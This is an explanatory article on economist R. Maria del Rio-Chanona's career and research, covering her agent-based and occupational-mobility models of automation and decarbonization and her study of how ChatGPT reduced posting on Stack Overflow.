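# R. Maria del Rio-Chanona: career and research from Oxford complexity economics to UCL

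## Education, posts and the Oxford school of complexity economics

R. Maria del Rio-Chanona is a Mexican researcher who studies how labour markets respond to large shocks: automation, the Covid-19 pandemic, the move away from fossil fuels and, since 2023, generative AI. She teaches computer science at University College London (UCL). Her best-known work includes *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), which presents a model of job changes that she built with Penny Mealy and others. It also includes a 2024 study, with Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, of the fall in posting on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared.

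Her first degree is in physics and her doctorate is in mathematics. She came to economics through a group at Oxford that works on complexity economics, which studies the economy as a system of many interacting, adapting agents that need not settle into equilibrium.

### From physics to economics

Del Rio-Chanona studied physics at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México (UNAM) from 2011 to 2016, according to *Rita Maria del Rio Chanona*, her participant page from the Santa Fe Institute's 2018 summer school on complex systems. The institute, in New Mexico, is the main center for research on complex systems. She gave her fullest account of her change of field in a 2019 interview on its podcast *Complexity*, titled *R. Maria del-Rio Chanona on Modeling Labor Markets & Tech Unemployment*.

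At school, she said, she hesitated between physics and psychology, and chose physics because people told her it would be easier to switch out of later. She loved the subject but sometimes felt that "the world needed a bit more economic solutions" than physics ones. She searched Google for "physicist economists", adding the UK because she liked the country, and found J. Doyne Farmer. Farmer, a physicist by training, had once tried to beat roulette with a computer hidden in a shoe, and she had seen the documentary about it. She was drawn to his insistence that economists can predict the economy, or at least understand it, if they test their models against data and show that they work. She wrote to him, they met when he happened to be travelling to Mexico, and she applied for the doctorate.

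The Economics Observatory, a British website on which economists answer public questions, noted during her doctoral years that she had also been a research intern at Imperial College London, Ryerson University in Toronto and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Complexity* places the IMF internship before the doctorate, but the collaboration lasted longer, since she credits the Fund's 2019 internship programme in a 2020 paper.

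The IMF work was about financial contagion, the spread of financial trouble from one country to others. In the IMF working paper *Evolution of the Global Financial Network and Contagion* (2018), Korniyenko, Patnam, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mapped who holds whose assets and simulated how shocks pass along those links. They found the system highly exposed to the United States and the United Kingdom, and increasingly to China and Hong Kong. A shock to the whole euro area also had a large effect, though shocks to single euro-area countries had little.

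Two years later, *The multiplex nature of global financial contagions* (del Rio-Chanona, Korniyenko and colleagues, 2020) refined the method. It represented 131 countries as a multiplex network, in which each layer links the same countries through a different kind of asset. One layer recorded holdings of equity, another debt, and another bank loans and deposits. In the simulations, which del Rio-Chanona wrote, a country falls into distress within a layer when a shock passes a threshold that depends on how much capital its financial system holds. A second threshold determines whether the distress spreads to the country's other kinds of asset.

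The usual practice is to add all the assets together into a single map. By keeping the layers separate, the team found up to twice as many "systemically important" countries, meaning those whose distress could spread widely. The size of the gap depends on where the modeller sets the thresholds, so the team had to try a range of values. This is a small example of a problem that agent-based modellers face in general.

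### Oxford, Vienna and London

At Oxford she joined the complexity economics group of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), which Farmer directs, while studying for her degree in mathematics. Her funders included Mexico's science council, its energy ministry and the investment firm Baillie Gifford. Del Rio-Chanona (2021) submitted her thesis, *Multi-agent, non-equilibrium, and network models of labour economics and financial contagion*, in Hilary term (January to March). The thesis, about 217 pages long, combines the IMF work with her newer research on jobs. She opens the abstract by arguing against equilibrium. The financial crisis, she argues, showed an economy in which people still had reasons to change what they were doing, and the pandemic showed that reaching an equilibrium can take years.

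From June 2021 to October 2023 she held a James S. McDonnell Foundation postdoctoral fellowship at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna. Before moving to UCL she was also a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Growth Lab, which studies why some countries grow richer than others. According to the Hub, she joined UCL after the fellowship, so she probably started there in late 2023 or soon after. She is a lecturer, the British equivalent of an assistant professor, in the computer science department's section for computational economics and finance. In January 2025 she joined the Hub's external faculty while keeping her UCL post.

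She is also an affiliated researcher at Cambridge. The Bennett School's *Maria del Rio-Chanona* profile still describes the Vienna fellowship in the present tense, but the Hub's dates are more reliable. Outside universities, she has worked with the IMF, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization.

Del Rio-Chanona has continued to work with Oxford researchers since finishing her degree there. Berryman (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *An agent-based model of the labour market*, names her and Farmer as supervisors and thanks her for weekly meetings that began during the Covid lockdowns. INET Oxford lists an article by Berryman, del Rio-Chanona, Farmer and others in *Nature Sustainability* in October 2026, on mismatches of skill and location in Brazil's labour market.

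### What complexity economists do differently

Complexity economists usually date their field to 1987, when ten economists and ten natural scientists spent ten days at the Santa Fe Institute discussing whether the world economy could be understood as an evolving complex system. Beinhocker, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Brief History of the Emergence of Complexity Economics*, trace the underlying ideas much further back in both the social and the physical sciences. In their *Introduction* to the same collection, Mealy, Bednar and colleagues define the approach as explaining large-scale patterns such as crises, inequality or growth by the interaction of many different agents, rather than deriving them from one "representative" agent who stands in for everybody.

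Most economic theory instead uses equilibrium models, in which the economist writes down what each household or firm is trying to maximise, then solves equations for the state in which all those choices fit together. In the simplest case, the solution is the price at which sellers want to sell exactly as much as buyers want to buy. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, acknowledge three advantages of this method. Economists can often solve such models with pen and paper, which makes them transparent. The same framework applies to consumers, banks and even parents. And when circumstances change in an unprecedented way, the modeller can let the agents maximise again under the new conditions.

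The drawback is that a model with a single representative household cannot include both rich and poor, and a model with perfectly rational people leaves out rules of thumb. The first criticism fits older equilibrium models better than many recent ones, which contain households with different incomes and wealth. Del Rio-Chanona's own criticism, made on *Complexity*, was that economists start from the equilibrium and ask how the economy deviates from it, so they look at the end point when they should be looking at the trajectory.

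An agent-based model is a computer simulation of how an economy changes over time. Individual workers, firms or traders follow stated rules, and the aggregate outcome emerges from their interaction. For example, a simulated household might cut its spending because its income fell last month. That leaves a shop with less cash, so it may hire fewer people before the program moves on to the next month. The program never solves for the price that balances supply and demand.

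Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona formally define an agent-based model with *N* separate agents. Each agent *i* has fixed attributes *aᵢ* and variables *xᵢ* that change over time, while the economy as a whole has variables *y* and constant parameters *θ*. The model is a probability rule that generates the current *x* and *y* from their past values, given the attributes and parameters. They illustrate this with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which an agent's race is an attribute and its position on the map is a variable. At each step, agents stay or move depending on how many of their neighbours were of the same race a step earlier, and *θ* is the tolerance threshold at which they leave.

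That definition does not require the economy to settle into a steady state. It also does not require the rules to be true, so Farmer's group relies heavily on data.

### Why the group insists on data

Schelling's model explains a pattern in American cities qualitatively. Most agent-based models of whole economies before about 2015 were also qualitative. Their builders drew the starting wealth of households or the size of firms from theoretical distributions, and were satisfied if the simulated economy had booms and slumps of roughly the right kind.

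Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call a model "data-driven" only if the modeller sets at least one characteristic of every agent from real records, or if the simulation follows at least one real series, such as unemployment, through time. The most data-driven models do both. On *Complexity*, del Rio-Chanona said she believes economists relied on axioms and theorems because for a long time they had so little data with which to check anything. She thinks mathematics also attracted them because a proof shows that a result is right, but people can then forget to ask whether its assumptions match the world. Now modellers can observe wages, job moves and spending directly. "If they fail, we know we're wrong," she said of models tested against data. She said Farmer usually responds to a colleague's idea by saying that it is probably true but they should test it.

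During the pandemic, Anton Pichler, Marco Pangallo, del Rio-Chanona, François Lafond and Farmer built a model of how British industries buy from and sell to one another. They added the government's actual restrictions on each industry and forecast the recession of the second quarter of 2020 before the official figures came out. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona report that the forecast was more accurate than those of most public and private institutions. Both also worked on a later model that followed a synthetic population of half a million people in the New York metropolitan area through the first lockdown. It reproduced an unusual feature of that recession, in which people on high incomes lost fewer jobs than the poor but cut their spending more. In the simulations, the economic damage was similar whether people stayed at home under government orders or out of fear.

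This is better evidence than a match with past booms and slumps. The British forecast is the stronger of the two results because the authors made it in advance, but it is one forecast of one unusual recession, in which the government had announced much of the shock.

### The objection about free parameters

Critics of agent-based models have long said that their builders can get any answer they like. An economist who assumes maximising behaviour can apply that one principle everywhere, but an agent-based modeller has to choose separate rules for how people look for work, how firms set wages, and so on. Most of these rules include a number that nobody has measured. To calibrate the model, the modeller runs it with many combinations of these numbers and keeps the combinations whose output looks most like the real economy. With enough such free parameters, some combination will nearly always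 fit, so a good fit is little evidence that the rules are right.

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona accept much of this. They agree that complicated models can easily fit a few broad regularities, and that no general theory of imperfectly rational behaviour has yet replaced maximisation. They reply that data can replace some assumptions. For the New York model, the team took people's movements from mobile-phone records instead of inventing rules for commuting or taking children to school, and used a single parameter for how far fear of infection reduced contacts. Modellers can check whether each remaining assumption improves forecasts for years not used in the calibration, and drop those that do not. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona add that equilibrium modellers also make arbitrary, though less visible, choices when they pick a mathematical form for people's preferences.

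The reply is persuasive about forecasting, because a model that is merely flexible should forecast badly. It is less persuasive about arbitrariness, because some of the arbitrary choices have moved from the rules to the preparation of the data. For New York, the team needed ad hoc assumptions to reconcile a survey of household spending with the national accounts, and the two authors say that modellers often write more code to set up the agents than to run them. They expect such approximations to shift some starting values by a few percentage points and leave the aggregate results almost unchanged, but they base this on experience, not proof. There is also no agreed way to calibrate the models, and they cite a comparison across 41 models in which no method clearly beat the others. They also acknowledge that the applications they review are success stories.

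### The 2026 Santa Fe volume

Their paper became a chapter of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV*, which the Santa Fe Institute's press published in February 2026. Its nine editors included del Rio-Chanona, Farmer, Mealy, Pangallo and Lafond. The press traces the series back to the 1987 workshop. Addison-Wesley published the first two volumes in 1988 and 1997, and Oxford University Press published the third in 2005.

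The new instalment has thirty-one chapters in two books, all free to download. Del Rio-Chanona says in the institute's announcement, *SFI Press launches "The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV"* (2026), that "the economy isn't a machine that always returns to balance." Lafond adds that the earlier volumes were about proving the ideas could work in principle, and that this one shows central banks, regulators and researchers using them.

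A publisher's announcement is bound to be upbeat, but there is some support for Lafond's point. INET Oxford's *Agent based modelling comes of age* describes a chapter on central banks written by staff at the central banks of Britain, Spain, Italy, Poland and Hungary. The method is clearly used in the banks' research departments, though that doesn't mean anyone uses it to set interest rates.

Besides editing the book, del Rio-Chanona co-wrote its introduction, its history of the field and a chapter on her own subject. *Beyond Efficiency*, the chapter she wrote with Frank and colleagues, treats generative AI and the green transition together as sources of unprecedented change in the labour market.

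## A network model of automation and job changes

Del Rio-Chanona's work on labour markets began in a conversation with Penny Mealy, an economist then at Oxford. Mealy proposed that two occupations are similar if the people in them do similar tasks. Paramedics and nurses both stitch and dress wounds, for example, and a taxi driver's work is much like a bus driver's. Farmer wanted to test the idea.

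In *What You Do at Work Matters* (2018), Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer linked occupations by how many work activities they share, then compared the links with records of job changes. People were significantly more likely to move into an occupation that shared activities with their old one, and the measure predicted moves better than existing measures did. On the podcast *Complexity*, del Rio-Chanona credited Mealy with driving the paper and said that most of the results were intuitive. The exception, which she called a "red alert", was that low-wage occupations tended to be both easier to automate and more polluting, so automation and climate policy could take jobs from the same people.

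The researchers needed more than a map of similar jobs to estimate how badly automation would hurt workers. People who lose a job look for another one, so the researchers had to model where those people would go and whom they would compete with there.

### How the model works

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy, Mariano Beguerisse-Díaz, François Lafond and Farmer first described the model in a 2019 preprint, *Automation and occupational mobility*. The *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* published the revised version, *Occupational mobility and automation*, in January 2021, with somewhat different figures.

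The model runs on an occupational mobility network, whose nodes are 464 American occupations and whose weighted links give the probability that a worker moves from one to another. This time the links are based on actual moves instead of shared activities. The team counted job changes between January 2010 and January 2017 in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. For simplicity, they gave everyone who changes jobs the same probability of staying in their occupation, 0.55 in the preprint, chosen to match how many Americans switch occupations in a year. So if a tenth of the waiters who switched occupation became cooks, the link from waiter to cook would have a weight of 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045.

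Each time step represents 6.75 weeks in the preprint's calibration. Employers first dismiss some workers and open some vacancies, partly through random turnover and partly in response to demand. In random turnover, every worker has a 1.6% chance of losing their job, and new vacancies amount to 1.2% of employment. To model demand, the researchers give each occupation a target number of jobs, and the program compares it with the actual number, meaning workers plus vacancies. Employers then close 16% of the gap. They dismiss about 16 more people if an occupation has 100 jobs too many, or open about 16 more vacancies if it has 100 too few. Workers can apply for these vacancies from the next step onwards.

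Every unemployed person then sends exactly one application. The probability that someone who last worked in occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is

*qᵢⱼ* = *vⱼAᵢⱼ* / Σₗ *vₗAᵢₗ*

where *vⱼ* is the number of vacancies in occupation *j* and *Aᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link from *i* to *j*. The sum underneath runs over all occupations and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unemployed cashier can go back to being a cashier or become a waiter or a care assistant. The link weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are 10, 10 and 40 vacancies. Multiplying each weight by its vacancies gives 5, 3 and 8, which add up to 16, so the chance of applying for a cashier's job is 5/16, or 31%. If shops then install self-service tills and cashier vacancies fall to 2, the products become 1, 3 and 8, which add up to 12.

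| Occupation | Link weight | Vacancies | Chance of applying | Vacancies after the cut | New chance of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 0.5 | 10 | 31% | 2 | 8% |
| Waiter | 0.3 | 10 | 19% | 10 | 25% |
| Care assistant | 0.2 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 67% |

Care assistants looking for a job now face more competition from former cashiers, even though care work itself has not changed. The team wanted to capture this indirect effect.

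Finally, each vacancy that received applications goes to one of its applicants at random. Because people apply without knowing where others have applied, some vacancies get several applications and others get none. If 1,000 people apply for 1,000 vacancies in an occupation, about 632 get a job. If 2,000 apply, about 865 do, so each applicant's chance falls from 63% to 43%. Unsuccessful applicants try again in the next step.

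Simulating millions of people is slow, so the team also derived equations for the average outcome when the number of workers is large. Their results closely match those of the full simulation for a workforce of at least 1.4 million.

### The Beveridge curve

The team checked the model against the Beveridge curve, the relationship between a country's vacancy rate and its unemployment rate. When there are many vacancies, people find work quickly and unemployment is low. In a recession, vacancies fall and unemployment rises, and in a recovery the reverse happens. However, unemployment is usually higher in the recovery than it was at the same vacancy rate in the recession, so the plotted curve forms an anticlockwise loop.

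When the team made total demand for labour rise and fall in a smooth wave, the model produced an anticlockwise loop close to the American one of 2007 to 2018. Economists have traditionally explained the loop by a change in the labour market's structure, such as employers and job seekers becoming worse at finding each other, but the simulation included no structural change.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the rates of random dismissals and new vacancies to fit that same curve. In the preprint, they report that gradually swapping the two rates, so that vacancies open faster than workers lose their jobs, makes the loop run clockwise. The model therefore shows that a business cycle alone can produce the loop, but it doesn't show that this is what happened in the United States. Del Rio-Chanona and Mealy acknowledge that they may have overfitted the curve.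 Calibrating the model without it changed the exact estimates for automation but kept the overall pattern.

### What automation does to unemployment

For their main experiment, the team estimated which jobs machines might take using scores by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne had asked experts whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, then trained a machine-learning algorithm on the answers to score the rest of the 702 occupations in their study. They concluded that around half of American jobs were at some risk.

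Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors treated each score as the share of an occupation's working hours that would disappear. They divided the remaining hours equally among all workers, so that the total number of jobs stayed the same. For example, suppose two occupations each have 100 people working 40 hours a week. If machines take over 75% of the hours in the first and 25% in the second, 1,000 and 3,000 weekly hours are left. Each of the 200 workers then has a 20-hour week, with 50 jobs in the first occupation and 150 in the second. In the simulation this change takes 30 years, but most of it happens within about ten.

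To isolate the effect of limited mobility, the team also ran the model on a "complete" network, in which anyone can move to any occupation equally easily. Even before automation, unemployment was 5.3% on the real network and 4.1% on the complete one. That is a 29% increase, as the team reports in the journal version, though they gave roughly 25% for the same two rates in the preprint. They also write in the journal version that limited mobility can account for more than a quarter of unemployment, which is slightly too high, since 1.2 points out of 5.3 is about 23%.

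Under automation, unemployment peaked at 6.7% on the real network and 4.7% on the complete one. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) rose from 2.1% to 2.6% on the real network and barely changed on the complete one. So automation raised unemployment even though it caused no net loss of jobs. The researchers think this happened because occupations with similar scores tend to be neighbours on the network, which leaves some people without good occupations to move into. They tested this explanation by shuffling the scores randomly among occupations, and the results supported it.

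An occupation's neighbours in the network also affect its long-term unemployment. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have about the same Frey and Osborne score, 0.72. In the journal version, long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides. The preprint had a rise of 19% and a fall of about the same size. Pharmacy aides can move fairly easily into occupations where demand is growing.

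Del Rio-Chanona liked to illustrate one result with an example, which she gave on *Complexity*, of a nephew asking whether to become a childcare worker or a statistical assistant. Childcare has the better automation score because machines are unlikely to take it over. But in the model, long-term unemployment rises among childcare workers and falls among statistical technicians. The technicians' skills let them move to growing occupations, while many people who lose other jobs can apply for childcare work.

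### Low wages and the choice of scores

Limited mobility also hurt low-wage occupations more often than high-wage ones. When the article came out, INET Oxford gave the example of food preparation workers, many of whom would look for work as cooks or cashiers, jobs that are also at high risk. It quoted del Rio-Chanona as saying that "low wage workers face a double hit" because they are more likely both to lose their jobs to technology and to see their alternatives disappear.

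But this finding depends on whose scores one uses. Del Rio-Chanona and Mealy repeated the experiment with scores by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had estimated how suitable each occupation was for machine learning. Total unemployment didn't noticeably change, and the network's effect on an occupation had no significant correlation with its wage. This is because Brynjolfsson's scores are similar for most occupations, so few jobs have to move between them, whereas Frey and Osborne's scores are mostly either high or low. Occupations with similar scores still had different outcomes in both experiments, so the evidence is much stronger for the general point about neighbours than for the double hit.

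In *How does automation affect your employment prospects?*, a 2021 article for the Institute for the Future of Work, the researchers wrote that their results depend strongly on highly uncertain estimates of risk. Del Rio-Chanona raised another problem on the podcast, which is that the scores measure whether a machine can do the work, not whether it will. It may be possible to build a robot waiter, she said, but cheaper to pay a person. The model does not account for this, and turns every score directly into lost hours.

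### Other assumptions

The assumption that total demand for labour stays constant has some historical support. Earlier waves of automation did not cause permanent mass unemployment, and working hours have fallen over the long run, though slowly. In the model, by contrast, if machines took over half of all working hours, the working week would halve, mostly within a decade. The team calls the shorter week a thought experiment. When they let total demand fall instead, automation put more people out of work in every occupation.

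The model leaves out wages because the researchers lacked public data on vacancies by occupation. In reality, a rush of applicants for childcare jobs might push down pay, and lower pay might lead employers to hire more people. Some of the harm simulated as unemployment could therefore take the form of lower wages. The model also leaves out geography, so a person in Maine can take a job in Arizona as easily as one next door. As a result, it probably overestimates how quickly people find work.

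A subtler problem is that the links record where people went between 2010 and 2017, but the model uses them as a guide to where people would like to apply. An occupation that had many vacancies in those years already has strong links for that reason, and the rule then multiplies those links by the occupation's current vacancies. The distortion seems small in practice, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the moves in the simulation and those in the data. But that test used job moves from the 2010s, and the network stays fixed while automation transforms the economy.

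The biggest gap is in how the model was tested. The main check uses the Beveridge curve, which describes the whole country, while the most interesting results concern single occupations. The team suggested calibrating the model on how employment in each occupation changed in past recessions, but left this for later. The percentages for dispatchers or pharmacy aides are therefore best read as illustrations.

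### Retraining and the two-tier workforce

The researchers used the model to suggest that governments offer retraining to people who are likely to be out of work for a long time, including some whose jobs look safe, rather than choosing people only by whether machines could take their jobs. They tested a simple version by adding links between occupations where long-term unemployment was rising substantially and occupations with shared work activities where it was falling. This reduced the damage from automation, but the test assumed that retraining was free and always worked, which is not true of real courses.

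In the 2019 interview on *Complexity*, del Rio-Chanona described two possible futures. In the good one, education helps people move into growing fields, which she guessed would include health care and analytical work. She stressed dignity as well as income, saying that people spend eight hours a day at work, so it matters that they are proud of it.

In the pessimistic scenario there is still no mass unemployment, but many people lack the skills for the new jobs, and employers find it cheaper to pay them badly than to run a robot. That would split the population by who can do high-skill work. She called this "a bit dystopic" and mentioned the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that only the rich will be able to afford technology that extends their memories and their lives.

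She was hopeful because she believed that people can learn skilled work with the right education and motivation, and that more than one policy could lead to a good outcome. She mentioned universal basic income, free health care and free education. The model doesn't test these opinions and hopes. It doesn't include wages, so it can't show whether a low-paid tier would emerge, and it doesn't include whether people enjoy their jobs.

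### Pandemic, power stations and Brazil

The model takes the targets for each occupation as inputs, so in principle researchers can use it for any shock that moves jobs between occupations. However, it leaves out the feedback that occurs when people who lose their jobs spend less and firms that cut production buy less from their suppliers, so that other employers need fewer workers. Farmer's group had captured some of this feedback in its forecast of Britain's 2020 recession by modeling a network of industries that buy from one another.

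Bücker, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of network in *Employment dynamics in a rapid decarbonization of the US power sector*, published in *Joule*, to study a plan to cut the sector's emissions by 95% before 2035. They estimated demand for workers with an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others, and used the occupational mobility network to see who could fill the jobs. From 2023 to 2034, while the country builds its new power system, 12 jobs appear for every one that an industry loses. Then construction slows and many of the new jobs disappear. Few occupations grow throughout, and the researchers expect skill mismatches to be especially troublesome in this second phase. The overall effect is modest compared with the normal ups and downs of the American labour market, particularly if the United States exports more clean-energy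 technology once its building boom ends.

The automation model and the power study were both about the United States. "Ironically, I'm a Mexican studying the labor market for the US," del Rio-Chanona said in 2019, explaining that the country had some of the best data. She also wanted to study the labor markets of Mexico and the rest of Latin America. The closest she has come is a study of Brazil with a team that included Mealy, who was by then affiliated with the World Bank as well as Oxford.

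*Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (Berryman, Bücker and colleagues, 2025) added geography to the 2021 model. Each node is an occupation in one of 16 regions, so a shop assistant in São Paulo is separate from one in Bahia. The team compared two paths to 2030, one with higher productivity in manufacturing and the other in agriculture. The manufacturing path has lower emissions and reduces deforestation more. It also causes less unemployment, although the national difference is small.

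The main finding is that low-paid workers do worst on both paths. Farm workers lose out even when agriculture becomes more productive, because farms then need fewer of them and the jobs they could move to are shrinking too. On the agricultural path, average unemployment rises by about 1.7 percentage points in Roraima and Rondônia, two states in the Amazon. As with the dispatchers, workers' prospects also depend on neighbouring occupations. Textile workers and clothing machinists in São Paulo face a similar change in demand on the manufacturing path, but the textile workers can find other jobs and the machinists mostly can't.

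Differences between occupations explain 43% to 46% of the variation in unemployment, and differences between regions explain little. Berryman and colleagues point out that they applied the same productivity increase everywhere, which leaves less room for regions to differ. Place still matters, because the job records show that Brazilians mostly change jobs within their own region.

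## ChatGPT and the decline of posting on Stack Overflow

The records behind the mobility networks show which jobs people left and where they went, but not why. During her fellowship in Vienna, del Rio-Chanona began looking for those reasons in digital trace data, the records people create when they use online services.

### Reddit and the Great Resignation

In April 2021, 3.9 million Americans quit their jobs, the highest rate in at least 30 years, and journalists began writing about a "Great Resignation". Del Rio-Chanona, Hermida-Carrillo and colleagues looked for its causes on r/jobs, a general Reddit forum about work, in *Mental health concerns precede quits* (2023). They had posted a first version, *Mental health concerns prelude the Great Resignation* (2022), three months before ChatGPT came out.

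The team searched posts from 2018 to 2021 for words such as "quit" and "resign". They found roughly 26,000 posts about quitting and compared them with an equal number of other posts from the same forum. A program then sorted the text into 90 topics by finding words that tend to occur together.

After the pandemic began, people wrote more about mental health in general, and the increase was larger in posts about quitting. But the link between the two subjects did not get stronger. The researchers concluded that more people had worries about their mental health, not that worried people had become more inclined to quit. They also concluded that this increase in worries probably contributed to the resignations.

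They showed that the share of posts about quitting moved roughly in line with the American quit rate, with a correlation of 0.57 in the first version. They did not follow individuals, so they could not see whether someone who wrote about quitting actually did.

### The question about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is generative AI, which produces content such as text, code or images. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns to process and produce language from large amounts of text. Much of that text comes from public websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers ask questions, strangers answer them, and anyone can read the exchange later.

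Del Rio-Chanona investigated whether people stopped posting on Stack Overflow once they could ask ChatGPT. She worked with Nadzeya Laurentsyeva, an economist at LMU Munich, and Johannes Wachs of Corvinus University in Budapest, who also had a post at the Vienna hub. Wachs belongs to a department of network science, the study of systems as nodes and links, and part of his support came from a project on the geography of software. The three posted a preprint in July 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in September 2024. In both versions, they thank Frank Neffke, among others, for comments.

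People wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week on Stack Overflow in 2016 and about 60,000 in 2022, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen to about 40,000. The authors describe this drop as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, but by their own figure of 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, it is closer to three years' worth.

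### The comparison sites

The sudden fall in posting after ChatGPT's release could have had another cause, so the team chose four sites that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users had less opportunity or less reason to switch to ChatGPT.

| Site | Subject | Posts collected | Why ChatGPT should have mattered less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Stack Overflow | Programming, in Russian | Over 900,000 | ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia |
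| Segmentfault | Programming, in Chinese | About 300,000 | ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange | University mathematics | 3.5 million | The free version was bad at mathematics |
| MathOverflow | Research mathematics | About 300,000 | The free version was bad at mathematics |

The free version of ChatGPT at the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The team had 58 million Stack Overflow posts going back to 2008, but the main analysis covers only January 2022 to May 2023.

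### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum's weekly posts fall from 1,000 to 720 after a chatbot appears, while posts on a comparison site fall from 200 to 180. The comparison site lost 10%, so the forum would presumably have fallen to 900 without the chatbot. It fell to 720, so the chatbot's estimated effect is a 20% reduction from 900.

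The team did the same with five sites and many weeks, using the equation

log(*Posts*ₚₜ) = *α*ₚ + *λ*ₜ + *β* × *Treated*ₚₜ + *ε*ₚₜ

where *p* is the site and *t* the week. The term *α*ₚ allows for some sites always being busier than others, and *λ*ₜ for weeks, such as holidays, when people post less everywhere. *Treated* equals one for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and zero in all other cases, so *β* measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The last term is random error. In the invented example *β* would be −0.223, because *e* to the power of −0.223 is 0.8. In the real data it was −0.163, which means a fall of 15%.

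That is the average over the six months. When the team estimated each week separately, they found a steady decline that began about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Most people quote the 25% figure.

The abstract of the preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), instead gives a 16% decline in posting. Both versions report an average decline of about 15% and a final decline of about 25%, but the preprint puts the average first and the journal version puts the final figure first. The averages differ slightly because the methods differ. The preprint used data from 2019 onwards, transformed the counts slightly differently and gave each site its own long-term trend. The journal analysis started in 2022, partly to leave out the burst of posting during the pandemic.

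Del Rio-Chanona and her coauthors treat their estimate of a 25% decline in posting as a lower bound. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If they posted less on the comparison sites as a result, the gap between those sites and Stack Overflow understates ChatGPT's effect.

The evidence is weaker for questions alone, which fell by only 10% on average, a drop that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Answers therefore account for much of the overall decline in posting. Among experienced users, answers fell more than questions, and the authors suggest that a shrinking audience gives people less reason to show off what they know.

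### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

Stack Overflow was in decline long before ChatGPT. Programmers asked a record 207,000 questions in March 2014, and the monthly number had nearly halved by November 2022 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). Many users blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners got a rough reception.

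If Stack Overflow was already declining faster than the comparison sites, it would have fallen behind them even without ChatGPT, and the difference-in-differences estimate would be misleading. Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors checked that the sites had moved similarly during 2022. They then repeated the analysis with a separate trend for each site and with data from 2019, and the result held.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) raise a harder problem in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. Comparing Stack Overflow with other websites cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 communities about hobbies. Posting in the advice communities did not fall after ChatGPT, and they could rule out any fall larger than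 3.4%. They also ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Posting trends in different types of community were already diverging fast enough to produce apparent effects as large as the published ones.

This is a serious warning about the method, but the evidence comes from Reddit, not Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki also write that no earlier study used a comparison group, over the same months, that AI could not easily replace. That is unfair to del Rio-Chanona's team, who chose their four comparison sites because AI could not easily replace them. Still, four sites are few. A hiring slump that affected mainly Western programmers, for example, would look the same in this analysis as an effect of ChatGPT.

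In an independent study, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (*Information Systems Research*, 2026), Xue and colleagues estimate an average fall of 14%, reaching 28% by May 2023. They made their comparisons within Stack Overflow, so the estimate doesn't depend on Russian programmers or mathematicians.

Those figures count only questions, for which del Rio-Chanona's average fall was 10%, so they are not directly comparable with the 15% and 25% they nearly match. Ibrahim and Zaki add that an earlier conference version of Xue's study put the fall at 2.6%. The two teams agree that posting fell and that the effect grew over time, but its exact size is less certain than the similar headline figures suggest.

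### Which posts disappeared

The fall varied by programming language. The team examined 69 languages and related technologies, and some of the largest falls were in widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. Languages with more projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, tended to lose more posts (correlation −0.45). The team attributes this to ChatGPT having more examples to learn from in those languages, which made it a better replacement for the forum. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, though not significantly, perhaps because more people were working on AI. The team could not use the comparison sites here because they label their posts differently, so this analysis relies on changes in each language's own trend.

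The decline would matter less if ChatGPT had only removed bad or repetitive questions. To test this, the team looked at the votes each post received from other users in its first five weeks and found no significant change in either direction. Duplicates can't explain much of the decline either, since they make up only about 3% of posts.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, find that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially, partly because simpler and weaker questions were the most likely to disappear. They also think that people who had already consulted ChatGPT had more time to write a good question.

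Del Rio-Chanona and her co-authors acknowledge that votes are a crude measure, and they suggested checking whether later questions were harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, using an AI system to grade 54,600 questions about Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions disappeared mainly in subjects on which the forum already had plenty of material.

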